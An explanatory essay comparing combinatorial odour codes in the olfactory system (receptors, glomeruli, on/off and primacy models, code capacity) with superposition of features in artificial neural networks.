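# Combinatorial odour codes and superposition in neural networks: how far the comparison holds

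## Two systems that represent more things than they have channels

A combinatorial code represents many things with few channels by giving each thing its own combination of channels. The sense of smell works this way. Artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, appear to do something similar, which researchers call superposition.

The fruit fly has about 50 types of odour receptor, humans have 350 to 400 and mice have about 1,000. The figures vary with the source and what it counts. Buck's Nobel lecture, *Unraveling the Sense of Smell* (2004), gives about 350 for humans. *Odor coding in the mammalian olfactory epithelium* (Kurian, Naressi and colleagues, 2021) gives about 400 intact genes in humans, 1,100 in mice and 2,000 in elephants. For the fly, *An integrated anatomical, functional and evolutionary view of the Drosophila olfactory system* (Benton,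 Mermet and colleagues, 2025) reports about 60 classes of olfactory neuron in the whole animal.

No one has a firm count of the odorants these receptors detect. Buck cites estimates that humans perceive 10,000 to 100,000 chemicals as having a distinct odour. Zhang and Sharpee (2016), in *A Robust Feedforward Model of the Olfactory System*, call 10,000 the most commonly cited number but say it is still debated. Mainland, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Human olfactory receptor responses to odorants*, refer to billions of odorous molecules. Even the lowest figure, 10,000, is about 25 odorants for every human receptor type.

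### From molecule to glomerulus

An odorant is a volatile molecule that an animal can smell. A natural odour is usually a mixture of several odorants, and the aroma of coffee has hundreds of components. In a mammal, odorants dissolve in the mucus of the nose and bind to receptors, which are proteins on the fine hairs of the olfactory sensory neurons. Binding activates the neuron, which sends a signal down its axon to the olfactory bulb, the first relay in the brain. There the axon ends in a glomerulus, a small knot of nerve endings that pools the signals of neurons with the same receptor type. Other neurons carry the pooled signal to the olfactory cortex.

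According to Buck, the mouse bulb has about 2,000 glomeruli, and the thousands of neurons that carry any one receptor type converge on two to four of them. Because those glomeruli carry much the same information, the mouse has closer to 1,000 independent channels than 2,000. If N is the number of channels and M is the number of things the code represents (its repertoire), M is much larger than N in the nose.

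This arrangement depends on the "one neuron, one receptor" rule, under which a mature sensory neuron carries only one receptor type. Buck's group found early evidence for the rule when they saw that each receptor gene was active in about one neuron in a thousand. Since the mouse has about a thousand such genes, this suggested one gene per neuron, and tests on single neurons later confirmed it. More recent single-cell sequencing, which Kurian and colleagues review, has qualified the rule by showing that immature neurons make low levels of several receptors, while the vast majority of mature ones make a single receptor at a high level.

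Insects have some exceptions to this rule. A few classes of fly neuron express more than one odour-specific receptor, usually from adjacent duplicated genes, according to *Multilayer regulation underlies the functional precision and evolutionary potential*. Benton and colleagues describe one "hybrid" class with working receptors from two different families. In the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, several glomeruli take input from neurons with different receptor types, according to *The olfactory pathway in the peracarid crustacean Parhyale hawaiensis (Malacostraca)*. Each case merges channels that would otherwise be separate, so a count of receptor genes slightly overstates N.

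### The discovery of the combinatorial code

Before 1991, nobody knew whether smell used few types of receptor or many. Smell might have worked like colour vision, in which the brain works out hue from the combined responses of three types of photoreceptor. A handful of odorant receptor types would then each respond to many odorants. Or there might have been many types, each responding to one odorant or a few. Buck and Axel (1991), in *A Novel Multigene Family May Encode Odorant Receptors*, cloned 18 receptor genes from the rat and estimated that the family had more than 100. The size of the family showed that there were many types of receptor, but not how many odorants each type responds to.

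In 1999, Bettina Malnic, of Buck's laboratory, and her colleagues exposed single mouse neurons to one odorant after another, using a fluorescent dye that tracks calcium to see which odorants each neuron responded to. They then isolated each responsive neuron and identified the receptor gene it used. The odorants came from four chemical classes and had chains of four to nine carbon atoms, so the team could compare molecules that differed by one carbon atom or one chemical group.

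Buck concludes from the response profiles of 14 neurons that one receptor responds to several odorants, one odorant activates several receptors, and different odorants activate different combinations of receptors. Smell has a large set of receptors, and their responses are broad and overlapping, as in colour vision. The combinations also partly explain how things smell. An acid and an alcohol that differed only in one chemical group always activated different sets of receptors. To humans, the acids smell rancid, sour or sweaty, while the alcohols smell herbal, woody or like orange.

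Fourteen neurons is a small sample from an animal with a thousand receptor types. But about a decade later another study, which Kurian and colleagues describe, tested 3,000 mouse neurons against 125 odorants, and again the vast majority of odorants each had their own combination. An item's codeword is the pattern it produces across all the channels when it is present alone, and w is the number of channels that one codeword switches on.

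### Layers, features and polysemantic neurons

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, each layer produces one list for every token (a word or piece of a word), typically thousands of numbers long. Each position in the list is a dimension. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each position separately, researchers call the positions neurons.

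A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three more precise definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude, say, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model relies on but no chemist has noticed yet. They chose the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Smell has an advantage here, because a chemist can identify the molecule in a sample.

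In the usual picture, each feature has a fixed vector, its feature direction, which it adds to the activations in proportion to how strongly the feature is active. Suppose a layer has three neurons. "French" adds 0.8 to the first neuron and 0.6 to the second, and "recipe" adds 0.6 to the second and 0.8 to the third. The second neuron responds to both French text and recipes, and a French recipe raises it by 1.2. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues write that in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to correspond to one clean feature.

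The superposition hypothesis holds that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, an active feature also looks like slight activity in others. The network can tolerate this error, called interference, as long as few features are active at once.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks, trained on artificial data, that represent more features than they have dimensions. The paper calls it very unclear how much of this result generalises to real networks.

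### What corresponds to what

| Part of the code | In the nose | In a network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item (M in the repertoire) | Odorant | Feature |
| Channel (N in all) | Glomerulus | Dimension or neuron |
| Codeword | Pattern of glomeruli for one odorant | Feature direction |
| Items present together (k) | Mixture | Set of active features |
| Strength of an item | Concentration | Activation strength |

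An odorant's concentration corresponds only loosely to a feature's activation strength. Doubling a feature's strength doubles what it adds to each dimension without changing its direction. However, Malnic's team found every time that raising an odorant's concentration activated additional receptors, which changes the codeword.

The match between glomerulus and dimension is also imperfect. A glomerulus is a physical object tied to a receptor, but in some parts of a network the dimensions are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) and undo it in the next set of weights. The model would behave identically, but every dimension would mean something else.

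In this area, "sparse" can mean either that each item activates few channels (small w) or that few items are present at once (small k). An odorant could activate half of all glomeruli and still be one of only three in the air.

The table raises three questions. How many items can the channels distinguish if only one is present at a time? How many can be present together and still each be identified? Where do the codewords come from?

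A code can identify every item when it appears alone and still fail to distinguish combinations of items. The *Combinatorial on/off Model for Olfactory Coding* treats glomeruli as channels that are either on or off. Suppose there are three such channels, and item A switches on channels 1 and 2, item B channels 2 and 3, and item C channels 1 and 3. Each item is easy to identify alone, but any two together switch on all three channels, so A with B looks the same as B with C. If the channels instead add their inputs, as the dimensions of a network do, the channel that both items share reads 2 and the other two read 1, which identifies the pair. The capacity for several items at once therefore depends on how a channel combines its inputs as well as on the codewords.

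An odorant activates whichever receptors it binds, and an animal cannot reassign the resulting codeword. By contrast, training sets a network's feature directions, which have no such chemical constraint.

### Who has connected the two fields

The main link between the two systems is compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. Let s be a list of M numbers, one per item, with only k of them nonzero. The channels supply N measurements, x = As, where A is a matrix with N rows and M columns, and column j is the codeword of item j. If N is smaller than M, infinitely many lists s fit the same x. But if k is small enough and A is suitably jumbled (random entries will do), the true s is the list that fits x with the smallest sum of absolute values. In smell, s records which odorants are in the air, and A holds the affinity of each receptor for each odorant.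 In a network, s holds the strengths of the features, and the columns of A are their directions.

*The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space* surveys models of the early olfactory system and notes that many assume some form of compressed sensing. The assumption is appealing because food odours typically contain between 3 and 40 kinds of molecule, according to *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors*. This makes k much smaller than M, so a disordered set of broadly tuned receptors can encode the odours without being specialised for any particular one.

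One difficulty is that the standard recovery method is an optimisation. Zhang and Sharpee point out that the olfactory system is poorly suited to running one because it mostly passes signals in one direction, and they built a model that uses simple thresholds instead. The mathematics also requires A to be random, or at least free of low-dimensional structure, and *The primacy model* notes that one such model leaves out the low-dimensional structure in how receptors bind odorants.

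*Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding* describes a model nose optimised to transmit as much information as possible. Most of its receptors ended up responding to most odorants, although nothing in the model forced them to. This is decent evidence that broad receptors are useful and not a mere by-product of how molecules bind to proteins, but it is weaker evidence that evolution selected them for their usefulness.

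Elhage and colleagues describe superposition in neural networks as very closely related to compressed sensing and to population codes in neuroscience, in which many neurons jointly represent one thing. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) connect all three in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They ran three pictures through a vision network, one of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The activations for the first two added up to roughly the activations for the third. Across ten further examples, the sum approximated the combined picture better than a baseline did in the network's activations, but not in the raw pixels. The equation x = As requires activations to add in this way, though ten examples is a small sample.

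*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) gives the description of superposition closest in form to the glomerular code, identifying each feature by the set of neurons that encodes it. It argues that overlaps between these sets can explain superposition, just as near-perpendicular directions can. It also reports such codes in networks that did not need to compute in superposition, so finding one does not show that a network was short of neurons.

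Little published work compares glomeruli with superposition directly. The closest is an engineering paper, *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (Deshpande, 2026). Deshpande inserted a "receptor" layer of 128 or 256 units and a "glomerular" layer of 32 or 64 into a network that identifies names of people, places and organisations in text. With only 1,000 training sentences per language, at least one olfactory variant had the best average score in each of six languages. However, Deshpande tested several variants and describes most of the results as near-ties with generic bottlenecks that are not modelled on olfaction. The exception was Bangla, where the best olfactory variant scored 8.47 percentage points above the best generic bottleneck. The design also differs from biology in the way that matters most for the comparison, because each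 glomerular unit can draw on all the receptor units, whereas a real glomerulus, with few exceptions, pools a single receptor type.

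## How an odour becomes a pattern of active glomeruli

Raising an odorant's concentration activates more receptors, so each odorant has a series of codewords, one for each concentration. Koulakov, Gelperin and Rinberg give the simplest quantitative account of this series in *Olfactory coding with all-or-nothing glomeruli* (2007), an earlier version of which they posted in 2006 as *Combinatorial on/off Model for Olfactory Coding*. They treat every glomerulus as either on or off. From this and one assumption about the concentrations at which glomeruli turn on, they calculate how finely a nose can judge concentration, how well it withstands damage and how many odours it can pick out of a mixture at once.

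### A threshold for every glomerulus and odorant

In the model, each glomerulus has a threshold concentration for each odorant and is on only above that threshold. A glomerulus that is among the first to respond to one odorant may be among the last to respond to another. With 350 channels and 10,000 odorants there would be 3.5 million thresholds, far more than anyone has measured, so the model describes them statistically. It assumes that the thresholds for any one odorant are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across about six orders of magnitude, so the same number of glomeruli switch on between concentrations of 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000.

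Let C be the concentration in units of the odorant's lowest threshold. The first glomerulus switches on at C = 1 and the last at about C = 1,000,000. In natural logarithms, the range has a length of A = ln(1,000,000), or about 14. Since N thresholds share this length evenly, each unit of ln C contains N/A of them, and the number of glomeruli that are on at concentration C is

w = N ln C / A.

With N = 350, roughly the number of human receptor types, each unit of ln C contains 25 thresholds, so every tenfold increase in concentration adds about 58 active glomeruli. About 58 are active at C = 10 and about 173, or roughly half, at C = 1,000. Once active, a glomerulus stays active as concentration rises, so the pattern at a high concentration includes every glomerulus active at lower ones.

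### The smallest noticeable change

Suppose that an animal notices a change in concentration as soon as one more glomerulus switches on. A small increase ΔC raises ln C by about ΔC/C, which switches on (N/A)(ΔC/C) further glomeruli. Setting this number to one gives

ΔC/C = A/N.

For N = 350 this is 14/350, or 4%. The formula no longer contains C, so the smallest noticeable change is the same percentage at every concentration. Psychologists call this proportionality Weber's law, and it holds approximately for many senses.

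The *Combinatorial on/off Model for Olfactory Coding* compares the 4% with measurements by the psychologist William Cain. The smallest change his subjects could detect ranged from 4% to 16%, depending on the odorant. It was 4% for butyl alcohol and 9% for amyl butyrate.

The match is encouraging, but 4% is a best case. It assumes that the brain can detect a single glomerulus switching on and that the thresholds are evenly spaced. If the thresholds fell at random with the same average gap, a 4% increase would switch on at least one glomerulus only 63% of the time. The spread between odorants is harder to explain, because A/N is the same for all of them. To get 16%, only about 88 glomeruli could have thresholds for that odorant within the range. Some odorants may bind only a quarter of the receptor types, but the model doesn't predict which ones.

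### Why large lesions do little harm

In experiments, removing large parts of the olfactory bulb had little effect on the faintest odour an animal could detect or on how well it told odours apart. The on/off model leads us to expect this, even though the code relies on combinations of glomeruli, because detection needs only one working glomerulus with a low threshold. If n glomeruli survive and their thresholds still cover the whole range, the lowest threshold is typically at ln C = A/n.

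A rat has about 1,000 receptor types. With all of them intact, A/n is 0.014. Removing half raises it to 0.028, and removing 90% raises it to 0.14. With 90% removed, the rat would need only about 13% more odorant to detect it, a difference that would be very easy to miss in a behavioural test. The smallest change in concentration the rat could notice would grow from 1.4% to 14%.

This calculation assumes that the lesion removes glomeruli regardless of what they respond to, but a surgeon removes a patch of neighbouring glomeruli. Burton, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping odorant sensitivities reveals a sparse but structured representation*, found that neighbouring glomeruli in the mouse tend to be most sensitive to chemically similar odorants. For seven of the nine chemical classes with enough data to test, the glomeruli clustered in every bulb. The clusters overlap considerably, but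 a badly placed lesion could still remove many of the glomeruli most sensitive to one class.

Most receptor types have their glomeruli in two separate parts of the bulb, so an animal that loses half a bulb may keep well over half of its receptor types. This duplication would explain the lesion results whether or not the model is correct, so they are fairly weak evidence for it.

### How binary real glomeruli are

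A real glomerulus responds more strongly as the concentration rises, until it reaches a maximum. The usual description is the Hill curve, in which the response, as a fraction of the maximum, is

r = C^H / (C^H + K^H).

K is the concentration that gives half the maximum response, and it replaces the threshold. H, the Hill coefficient, sets the steepness. The response rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum when the concentration increases by a factor of 81^(1/H), or 4.4/H in natural-log units. This is an 81-fold increase when H = 1, and as H becomes very large the response approaches an on-off switch.

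According to the *Combinatorial on/off Model for Olfactory Coding*, the binary version still describes the population as long as A is much larger than 1/H, meaning that the range of thresholds is much wider than the rise of any one curve. This condition holds with A = 14 and H = 1, but at a middling concentration about 4.4/14 of the glomeruli, or 110 out of 350, still respond at between 10% and 90% of their maximum.

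When the half-maximum points are evenly spaced, the Hill curves still sum to N ln C / A, except near the two ends of the range. Glomeruli with K just below the current concentration respond less than a switch would, but those with K just above it respond more, and these errors cancel. The binary model therefore describes total activity well, but the response of any one glomerulus less accurately.

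Measured curves vary greatly in steepness. *Implications for human odor sensing revealed from the statistics of odorant-receptor interactions* covers 535 pairs of odorants and human receptors, of which 317 fitted a Hill curve well. In its examples, H ranges from 0.3 to 6.6. At 6.6, the response rises from 10% to 90% as the concentration roughly doubles, so the receptor is close to a switch. At 0.3, the same rise requires the concentration to increase more than two million times, which is wider than the model's whole range. *Glomerular and Mitral-Granule Cell Microcircuits Coordinate Temporal and Spatial Information Processing* cites experimental values of H from 0.1 to 18. At H = 0.1, 1/H is 10 and the condition fails, so the binary picture holds only if curves this shallow are uncommon.

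A channel's activity can also fall below its resting level, so describing the channel as either on or off is incomplete. Fly sensory neurons fire at a steady rate in clean air, and some odorants reduce that rate. *Odor-evoked inhibition of olfactory sensory neurons drives olfactory perception in Drosophila* reports that this inhibition alone can produce the full range of behaviour from attraction to avoidance, so the brain evidently uses it. In the human data, too, 60 of the 535 pairs showed a decrease.

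Some olfactory channels probably do switch off again at high concentrations. *Perceptual constancy for an odor is acquired through changes in primary sensory* describes mouse neurons whose responses to high concentrations of two odorants, ethyl tiglate and hexyl acetate, fade quickly. This probably happens because the neurons have very high electrical resistance. By Ohm's law, the current from their receptors would raise the voltage across the membrane by 800 millivolts or more, but the voltage reaches a ceiling and stays there. The sodium channels that generate nerve impulses then lock in an inactive state, and no impulses travel down the axon. The researchers do not know whether this happens with every odorant. Where it does, the pattern at a high concentration no longer includes all the glomeruli that were active at a low one.

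Koulakov and his co-authors argue that on/off responses would be enough to explain the abilities they consider, not that the brain uses a binary code. The graded curves do not undermine that argument, because a brain that also reads the strength of each response has strictly more information. The assumption that thresholds are evenly spread matters more, and recordings from whole populations of glomeruli test it.

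### How many glomeruli one odorant activates

Hallem and Carlson tested the antennal receptors of the adult fruit fly with more than 100 odours (*Coding of odors by a receptor repertoire*, 2006). Few receptors responded strongly to any one odour, though the number depended on the odour's chemical class. The receptors ranged along a continuum from those that responded to few odours to those that responded to many.

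The fly larva is easier to survey completely because it has only 21 olfactory sensory neurons. Asahina, Louis and colleagues (2009), in *A circuit supporting concentration-invariant odor perception in Drosophila*, found that ethyl butyrate, which smells fruity to humans, activated three of them. *Translation of sensory input into behavioral output via an olfactory system* (2008) reports that the larva's receptors are more selective at lower doses, and that the larva uses different receptors to respond to different concentrations of the same odorant.

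Burton and colleagues imaged the top surface of both olfactory bulbs in four anaesthetised mice. The sensory neurons carried a fluorescent protein that brightens when they are active. The team tested 185 odorants, starting at around one picomolar (a millionth of a millionth of a mole per litre) and raising the concentration in tenfold steps until at least one glomerulus responded reliably, up to a maximum of about a thousand times the starting concentration. The odorants that evoked a response activated a median of two of the estimated 150 to 160 glomeruli in view. About 29% of the responsive glomeruli responded to just one of the 185 odorants, and only 19% responded to more than five.

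The procedure was bound to give small numbers of active glomeruli because the team stopped raising the concentration soon after the first response. They therefore presented 159 of the odorants to two more mice at ten times the concentration. Selectivity fell only a little, although the share of glomeruli that responded to only one odorant dropped to 12%. To examine a larger increase, they used older recordings that included 31 of the same odorants at about 1,000 times the concentration. In those recordings, the median odorant activated five glomeruli, and the middle half of the odorants activated between 2 and 23.

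| Stimulus | Active channels | Share of the channels in view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly larva, ethyl butyrate | 3 of 21 neurons | 14% |
| Mouse, lowest effective concentration | median 2 of about 155 glomeruli | 1% |
| Mouse, about 1,000 times as concentrated | median 5 of about 155 (middle half 2 to 23) | 3% (1% to 15%) |
| On/off model at C = 1,000 | half of all glomeruli | 50% |

"Sparse", meaning a small w, therefore describes the mouse's code fairly well for faint odours but much less well for strong ones, a quarter of which activated 23 or more of the glomeruli in view. This effect of concentration also helps to explain why earlier work found so many broadly tuned receptors. Tests on isolated receptors have used concentrations four to six orders of magnitude above Burton's, and a receptor that does not respond to an odorant at a picomolar concentration may respond well at a micromolar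 one.

It is less clear which concentrations matter to a mouse outside the laboratory, because good measurements of natural odours in air are rare. Burton and colleagues point out that many odorants seem to fall within the low range they tested, even close to the source, and that mice can detect some odorants at those concentrations or lower. Sparse patterns are therefore probably normal for a mouse and not just a product of the experiment.

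### Thresholds that crowd towards the top

These counts are hard to reconcile with evenly spread thresholds. For the about 155 glomeruli in view, w = N ln C / A predicts about 25 more active glomeruli for each tenfold increase in concentration, and about 76 more for a thousandfold increase. The median in the mouse rose by about three. The older recordings used a less sensitive fluorescent protein, so they must have missed some weak responses, and the true range of thresholds may be wider than six orders of magnitude. But even if A were doubled, the formula would still predict 38 more active glomeruli for a thousandfold increase.

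Si, Kanwal and colleagues (2019) found a distribution of thresholds that fits better than the even one. In *Structured Odorant Response Patterns across a Complete Olfactory Receptor Neuron Population*, they recorded from all the olfactory neurons of the fly larva over a range of concentrations, and the sensitivities followed a power law. A few pairs of neuron and odorant were extremely sensitive and most were not. The number of thresholds below a concentration C then grows in proportion to C^a, where a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in concentration multiplies the number of active neurons by a fixed factor, whereas the even distribution would add a fixed number. The pattern therefore stays small over much of the range and grows mostly at high concentrations. The counts at low concentration suggest that the thousand receptor types of a mouse follow the same law as the larva's 21 neurons,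 but this is a guess.

This is a problem for the on/off model. If the rest of the bulb behaves like the part that Burton and colleagues imaged, a thousandfold increase in concentration activates only about 20 more of the mouse's receptor types, or one for each increase of nearly 40%. With evenly spread thresholds, each increase of 1.4% activated another type. The estimate is crude because it uses medians from two different sets of recordings, but it suggests that on/off responses alone would be a poor measure of a faint odour's strength. Much of the information about strength would have to come from the size of each glomerulus's response. Response size does carry this information. *Voltage imaging in the olfactory bulb using transgenic mouse lines* reports that raising the concentration of an odorant about 90-fold increased both the number of active glomeruli and the size of their responses.

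*Distinct information conveyed to the olfactory bulb by feedforward input* reports that, as the concentration rose, the patterns at neighbouring concentrations became more alike, until at the top of the range they differed little more than repeated trials at the same concentration. Even spacing would produce this, because each step adds the same number of glomeruli to an ever larger set. A power law would too, once the sensitive receptors are saturated, so the result does not distinguish between them.

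### Codes that use the order of activation

An odour activates more glomeruli as its concentration rises, so if ten more become active, the odour may have become stronger or a different odour may have arrived. Yet an animal has to recognise the smell of food both from a distance, when it is faint, and up close, when it is strong. Inhibitory neurons in the bulb could help by scaling down each glomerulus's output according to the total activity. Alternatively, the brain could ignore most of the pattern and use only the glomeruli that respond first.

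The second solution relies on which glomeruli respond first during a sniff. As air flows in, the concentration at the receptors rises from zero, so the glomeruli with the lowest thresholds respond first. A stronger odour makes them all respond sooner but, in the simplest case, in the same order. Under a primacy code, the set of the first p glomeruli to respond identifies the odour, where p is a fixed number, and later responses do not count. In the on/off model with N = 350, the first ten glomeruli are the ones that are on at about 1.5 times the detection threshold (where ln C = 10 × 14/350 = 0.4). Even when an odour is strong, the brain would in effect use the codeword that the same odour produces when faint.

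Zwicker (2019), in *Primacy coding facilitates effective odor discrimination when receptor sensitivities are tuned*, studied primacy coding with a simple model. Each glomerulus adds up the concentrations of the molecules present, weighted by its sensitivity to each, and the p most strongly excited glomeruli form the primacy set. Doubling every concentration doubles every excitation, so the primacy set stays the same. Zwicker also suggests that the bulb could select this set using granule cells, inhibitory neurons that pool the activity of all the glomeruli and could silence the rest once enough glomeruli had responded.

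The primacy code gives a second explanation for the harmless lesions. A primacy set is a choice of p glomeruli out of N, so the most information it can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices. Halving N removes about p bits. Zwicker calculates that a rat that loses half its receptor types loses about 10% of the information, while a fly, with only 50 types, could lose almost 50%. The fly's loss depends on p and is about 31% for p = 8. This predicted difference between species can be tested. The rat's 10% is still a large loss, because losing 8 bits divides the number of possible sets by 256. A rat may seem unimpaired mainly because experimenters ask it to tell apart only a handful of odours.

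A primacy code, unlike the on/off model, is weakened by any receptor type that is very sensitive to every odour. Such a type would join every primacy set, taking up a place without carrying information. Several such types could make the whole array useless. In Zwicker's model, the code works well only if the sensitivities are balanced, so that every receptor type is among the first to respond to some odours but not to others.

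### Testing order against primacy

A primacy code ignores the order in which the first p glomeruli become active, and all activity after them. Other proposed codes keep more of the timing information. John Hopfield suggested that the exact delays between glomeruli identify an odour, which works if a change in concentration shifts every glomerulus's activation time by the same amount. Measurements may not support this assumption. An order code makes a weaker assumption and uses only the rank of each glomerulus in the activation sequence.

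In *Order code in the olfactory system* (2025), Samoilova, Harvey and colleagues compared order with primacy in mice. The team included Koulakov and Rinberg, who also helped develop the on/off model. They presented 24 stimuli (8 single odorants and 16 two-part mixtures) at two concentrations to seven mice. The same glomerulus sits in a slightly different place in each animal, so the team could not match glomeruli by position. Instead, they built a shared map in which glomeruli that rank odorants similarly lie close together. When an odour arrives, activity spreads across this map from the most sensitive glomeruli to the least, and the direction of spread identifies the odour.

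To test the order code, the team compared an odour's signature in one mouse with the average signatures from the other six and picked the nearest. In a second test, they matched signatures between the two concentrations within a mouse. Both tests identified the odour correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing among 24 odours. They then repeated the tests with a primacy code, in which the earliest glomeruli all counted equally and the rest were ignored. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the order code. The first few glomeruli seem to provide most of the information needed to identify an odour, at least among these 24.

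The study also tested an evolutionary prediction. If an odour's identity depends on the primacy set, a receptor that is never among the first to respond to any odour is useless, and its gene should decay. Using 65 odorants, two mice and p = 10, the researchers found significantly fewer such receptors than in the same data with the sensitivities shuffled. This is evidence that sensitivities are arranged as a primacy code needs, though other codes might benefit from that arrangement too. Neither this test nor the identification test shows which code the mouse uses, because both measure the information in the glomeruli and not how the rest of the brain uses it.

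Both codes work only if the sequence stays roughly the same when the concentration changes, which depends on the shape of the response curves. Si and colleagues found that all the larva's neurons share one dose-response function and differ only in sensitivity. Such curves never cross, so the neuron that responds most at one concentration responds most at all of them. Two Hill curves with the same maximum but different steepness cross at exactly one concentration, and the human receptors ranged from 0.3 to 6.6 in steepness. The sequence therefore probably changes somewhat with concentration in mammals. This would disrupt an order code more than a primacy code, which is unaffected as long as the same glomeruli remain among the first p.

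Samoilova and colleagues imaged mitral and tufted cells, which carry a glomerulus's output to the rest of the brain, and treated their activity as a stand-in for receptor responses, whereas Burton's team had imaged the incoming sensory neurons. Input and output can differ considerably. *Heterogeneous monotonic and non-monotonic responses to odor in mitral/tufted glomeruli* reports that the output rises steadily with concentration in some glomeruli but not in others. Two concentrations are too few to reveal a curve that rises and then falls, so we don't know how well either code would work across the thousandfold range over which the input patterns change so much.

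## How many odours the code can tell apart one at a time

If only one odorant is present at a time, a nose can tell two odorants apart whenever their codewords differ. The number of odorants it can distinguish this way is therefore the number of usable codewords, which is easy to count if each channel is either on or off.

### Counting the patterns

N on/off channels have 2^N possible patterns. For the fly's 50 receptor types, this is about 10^15. *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* uses this figure to show how much a small set of receptors could encode in principle. *Implications for human odor sensing revealed from the statistics of odorant-receptor interactions* gives a figure of about 10^99 for humans, based on 330 receptor types.

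These numbers are far larger than any repertoire of odours requires. Fourteen on/off channels have 16,384 patterns, enough to give each of 10,000 odorants its own. A nose would need only 14 receptor types instead of 350 to tell those odorants apart if it could assign patterns to them freely and read the patterns without error.

Most of the 2^50 patterns have around 25 channels on, whereas real odorants often activate only a few. If every codeword has exactly w channels on, the number of patterns is "N choose w", or N!/(w!(N − w)!). For N = 50 and w = 5, there are 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 ways to pick five channels in order. Each set of five can be picked in 120 orders, so there are 2,118,760 patterns. Fixing w at 5 leaves about one in 500 million of the original 10^15 patterns.

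The count rises steeply with w. Of the roughly 155 mouse glomeruli that Burton and colleagues imaged, a faint odorant activated a median of two, and there are only 11,935 ways to choose two. At about 1,000 times the concentration the median was five, and there are almost 700 million ways to choose five. In the whole nose, the same share as two in 155 would be about 13 of 1,000 receptor types, which would allow more than 10^29 patterns.

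Adding channels helps less than raising w. In a code with a fixed w, such as the primacy code that Zwicker studied, the information it can carry grows roughly in proportion to w but only with the logarithm of N. At w = 5, the fly's 50 channels can carry at most 21 bits and the mouse's 1,000 channels at most 43. That doubling in bits still raises the number of possible patterns from about 2 million to about 8 trillion.

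### What tolerance to noise costs

Two codewords that share four of their five channels are easy to confuse. If noise silences the first odorant's fifth channel and switches on the second's, the first odorant looks exactly like the second. A reliable code therefore needs codewords that differ in more channels.

Suppose any two codewords share at most two channels. Each then has at least three channels that the other lacks, so they differ in at least six places. If noise flips any two channels, the resulting pattern is two changes away from the true codeword and at least four from every other, so a decoder that picks the nearest codeword is always right.

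Under this rule, no set of three channels can occur in more than one codeword. Fifty channels form 19,600 sets of three, and each codeword uses ten of them, so at most 19,600/10 = 1,960 codewords can exist.

If two codewords may share at most one channel, no pair of channels can appear in more than one codeword. The 50 channels form 1,225 pairs and each codeword uses ten, so there can be at most 122 codewords. Counting the codewords that contain each channel lowers the limit to 120. Those that contain channel 1 can share no other channel, so each needs its own four from the other 49, and there can be at most 12 of them. The same is true of every channel, so the 50 channels can appear at most 600 times in total, and each codeword accounts for five of those appearances.

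| Channels two codewords may share | Wrong channels the decoder can always correct | Upper limit on codewords (N = 50, w = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 2,118,760 |
| 3 | 1 | 45,080 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,960 |
| 1 | 3 | 120 |
| 0 | 4 | 10 |

Mathematicians call such a set of codewords, all with the same number of channels on, a constant-weight code. The limits in the table are upper bounds, and a code that large may not exist. A lower bound comes from choosing codewords one at a time and crossing out every pattern too close to each choice. If two codewords may share at most two channels, each choice rules out itself and the 10,125 patterns that share three or four channels with it. After 209 choices, some of the 2,118,760 patterns must remain, so a code of at least 210 codewords exists. The largest possible code therefore has between 210 and 1,960 codewords.

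As the array gets larger, the number of codewords grows exponentially with N, as does the number of nearly perpendicular directions in N dimensions. For the codewords, this requires that w and the permitted overlap grow in proportion to N, and that the permitted overlap is more than chance would produce.

Chemistry determines which codeword each odorant gets, so the codewords in a nose cannot be chosen in this way. Suppose that each of 10,000 odorants activated five of 50 channels at random. A given odorant would share three or more channels with about 48 others, and about 24 pairs of odorants would have identical codewords. Yet a randomly chosen pair would almost always be easy to distinguish. Zwicker calculates that two unrelated odours differ in their first four glomeruli out of 50 more than 99.99% of the time. Telling apart a sample of pairs is therefore weak evidence that all the odours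 in a large repertoire can be told apart.

Maximum separation may not be what an animal needs, either. *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* argues that a good code should also preserve similarity, so that an animal can judge which odours are alike. A code built only to resist errors would separate the smells of two ripe fruits as widely as the smells of fruit and smoke.

### Unequal and correlated channels

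Even without noise, N channels carry N bits only if all 2^N patterns are equally common. The general measure is the entropy of the patterns,

I = −Σ P(a) log2 P(a),

where P(a) is the probability of pattern a and the sum runs over all patterns. Zwicker, Murugan and Brenner (2016), in *Receptor arrays optimized for natural odor statistics*, used this formula to work out what an ideal set of receptors would look like. To reach N bits, each channel must be on for half of all the odours the animal meets, and no two channels may be correlated.

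A channel that is on with probability q carries −q log2 q − (1 − q) log2(1 − q) bits. This is 1 bit at q = 1/2 and 0.47 bits at q = 1/10. Fifty independent channels, each on for a tenth of odours, carry 23.4 bits, enough to distinguish about 11 million equally likely patterns.

Correlation between channels takes away more information. Two channels that are each on half the time carry 2 bits if they are independent, but only 1 bit if they always agree, because the second then adds nothing. If they agree 90% of the time, the patterns on-on and off-off each have probability 0.45 and the other two have 0.05 each. The entropy is then 1.47 bits, so the second channel adds less than half a bit.

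Zwicker and colleagues simulated eight receptors responding to odours made from 16 possible odorants, each present a quarter of the time. A random array carried 6.15 bits of information and a computer-optimised array carried 7.83, out of a possible 8. These amounts are equivalent to 71 and 228 equally likely patterns, out of a possible 256.

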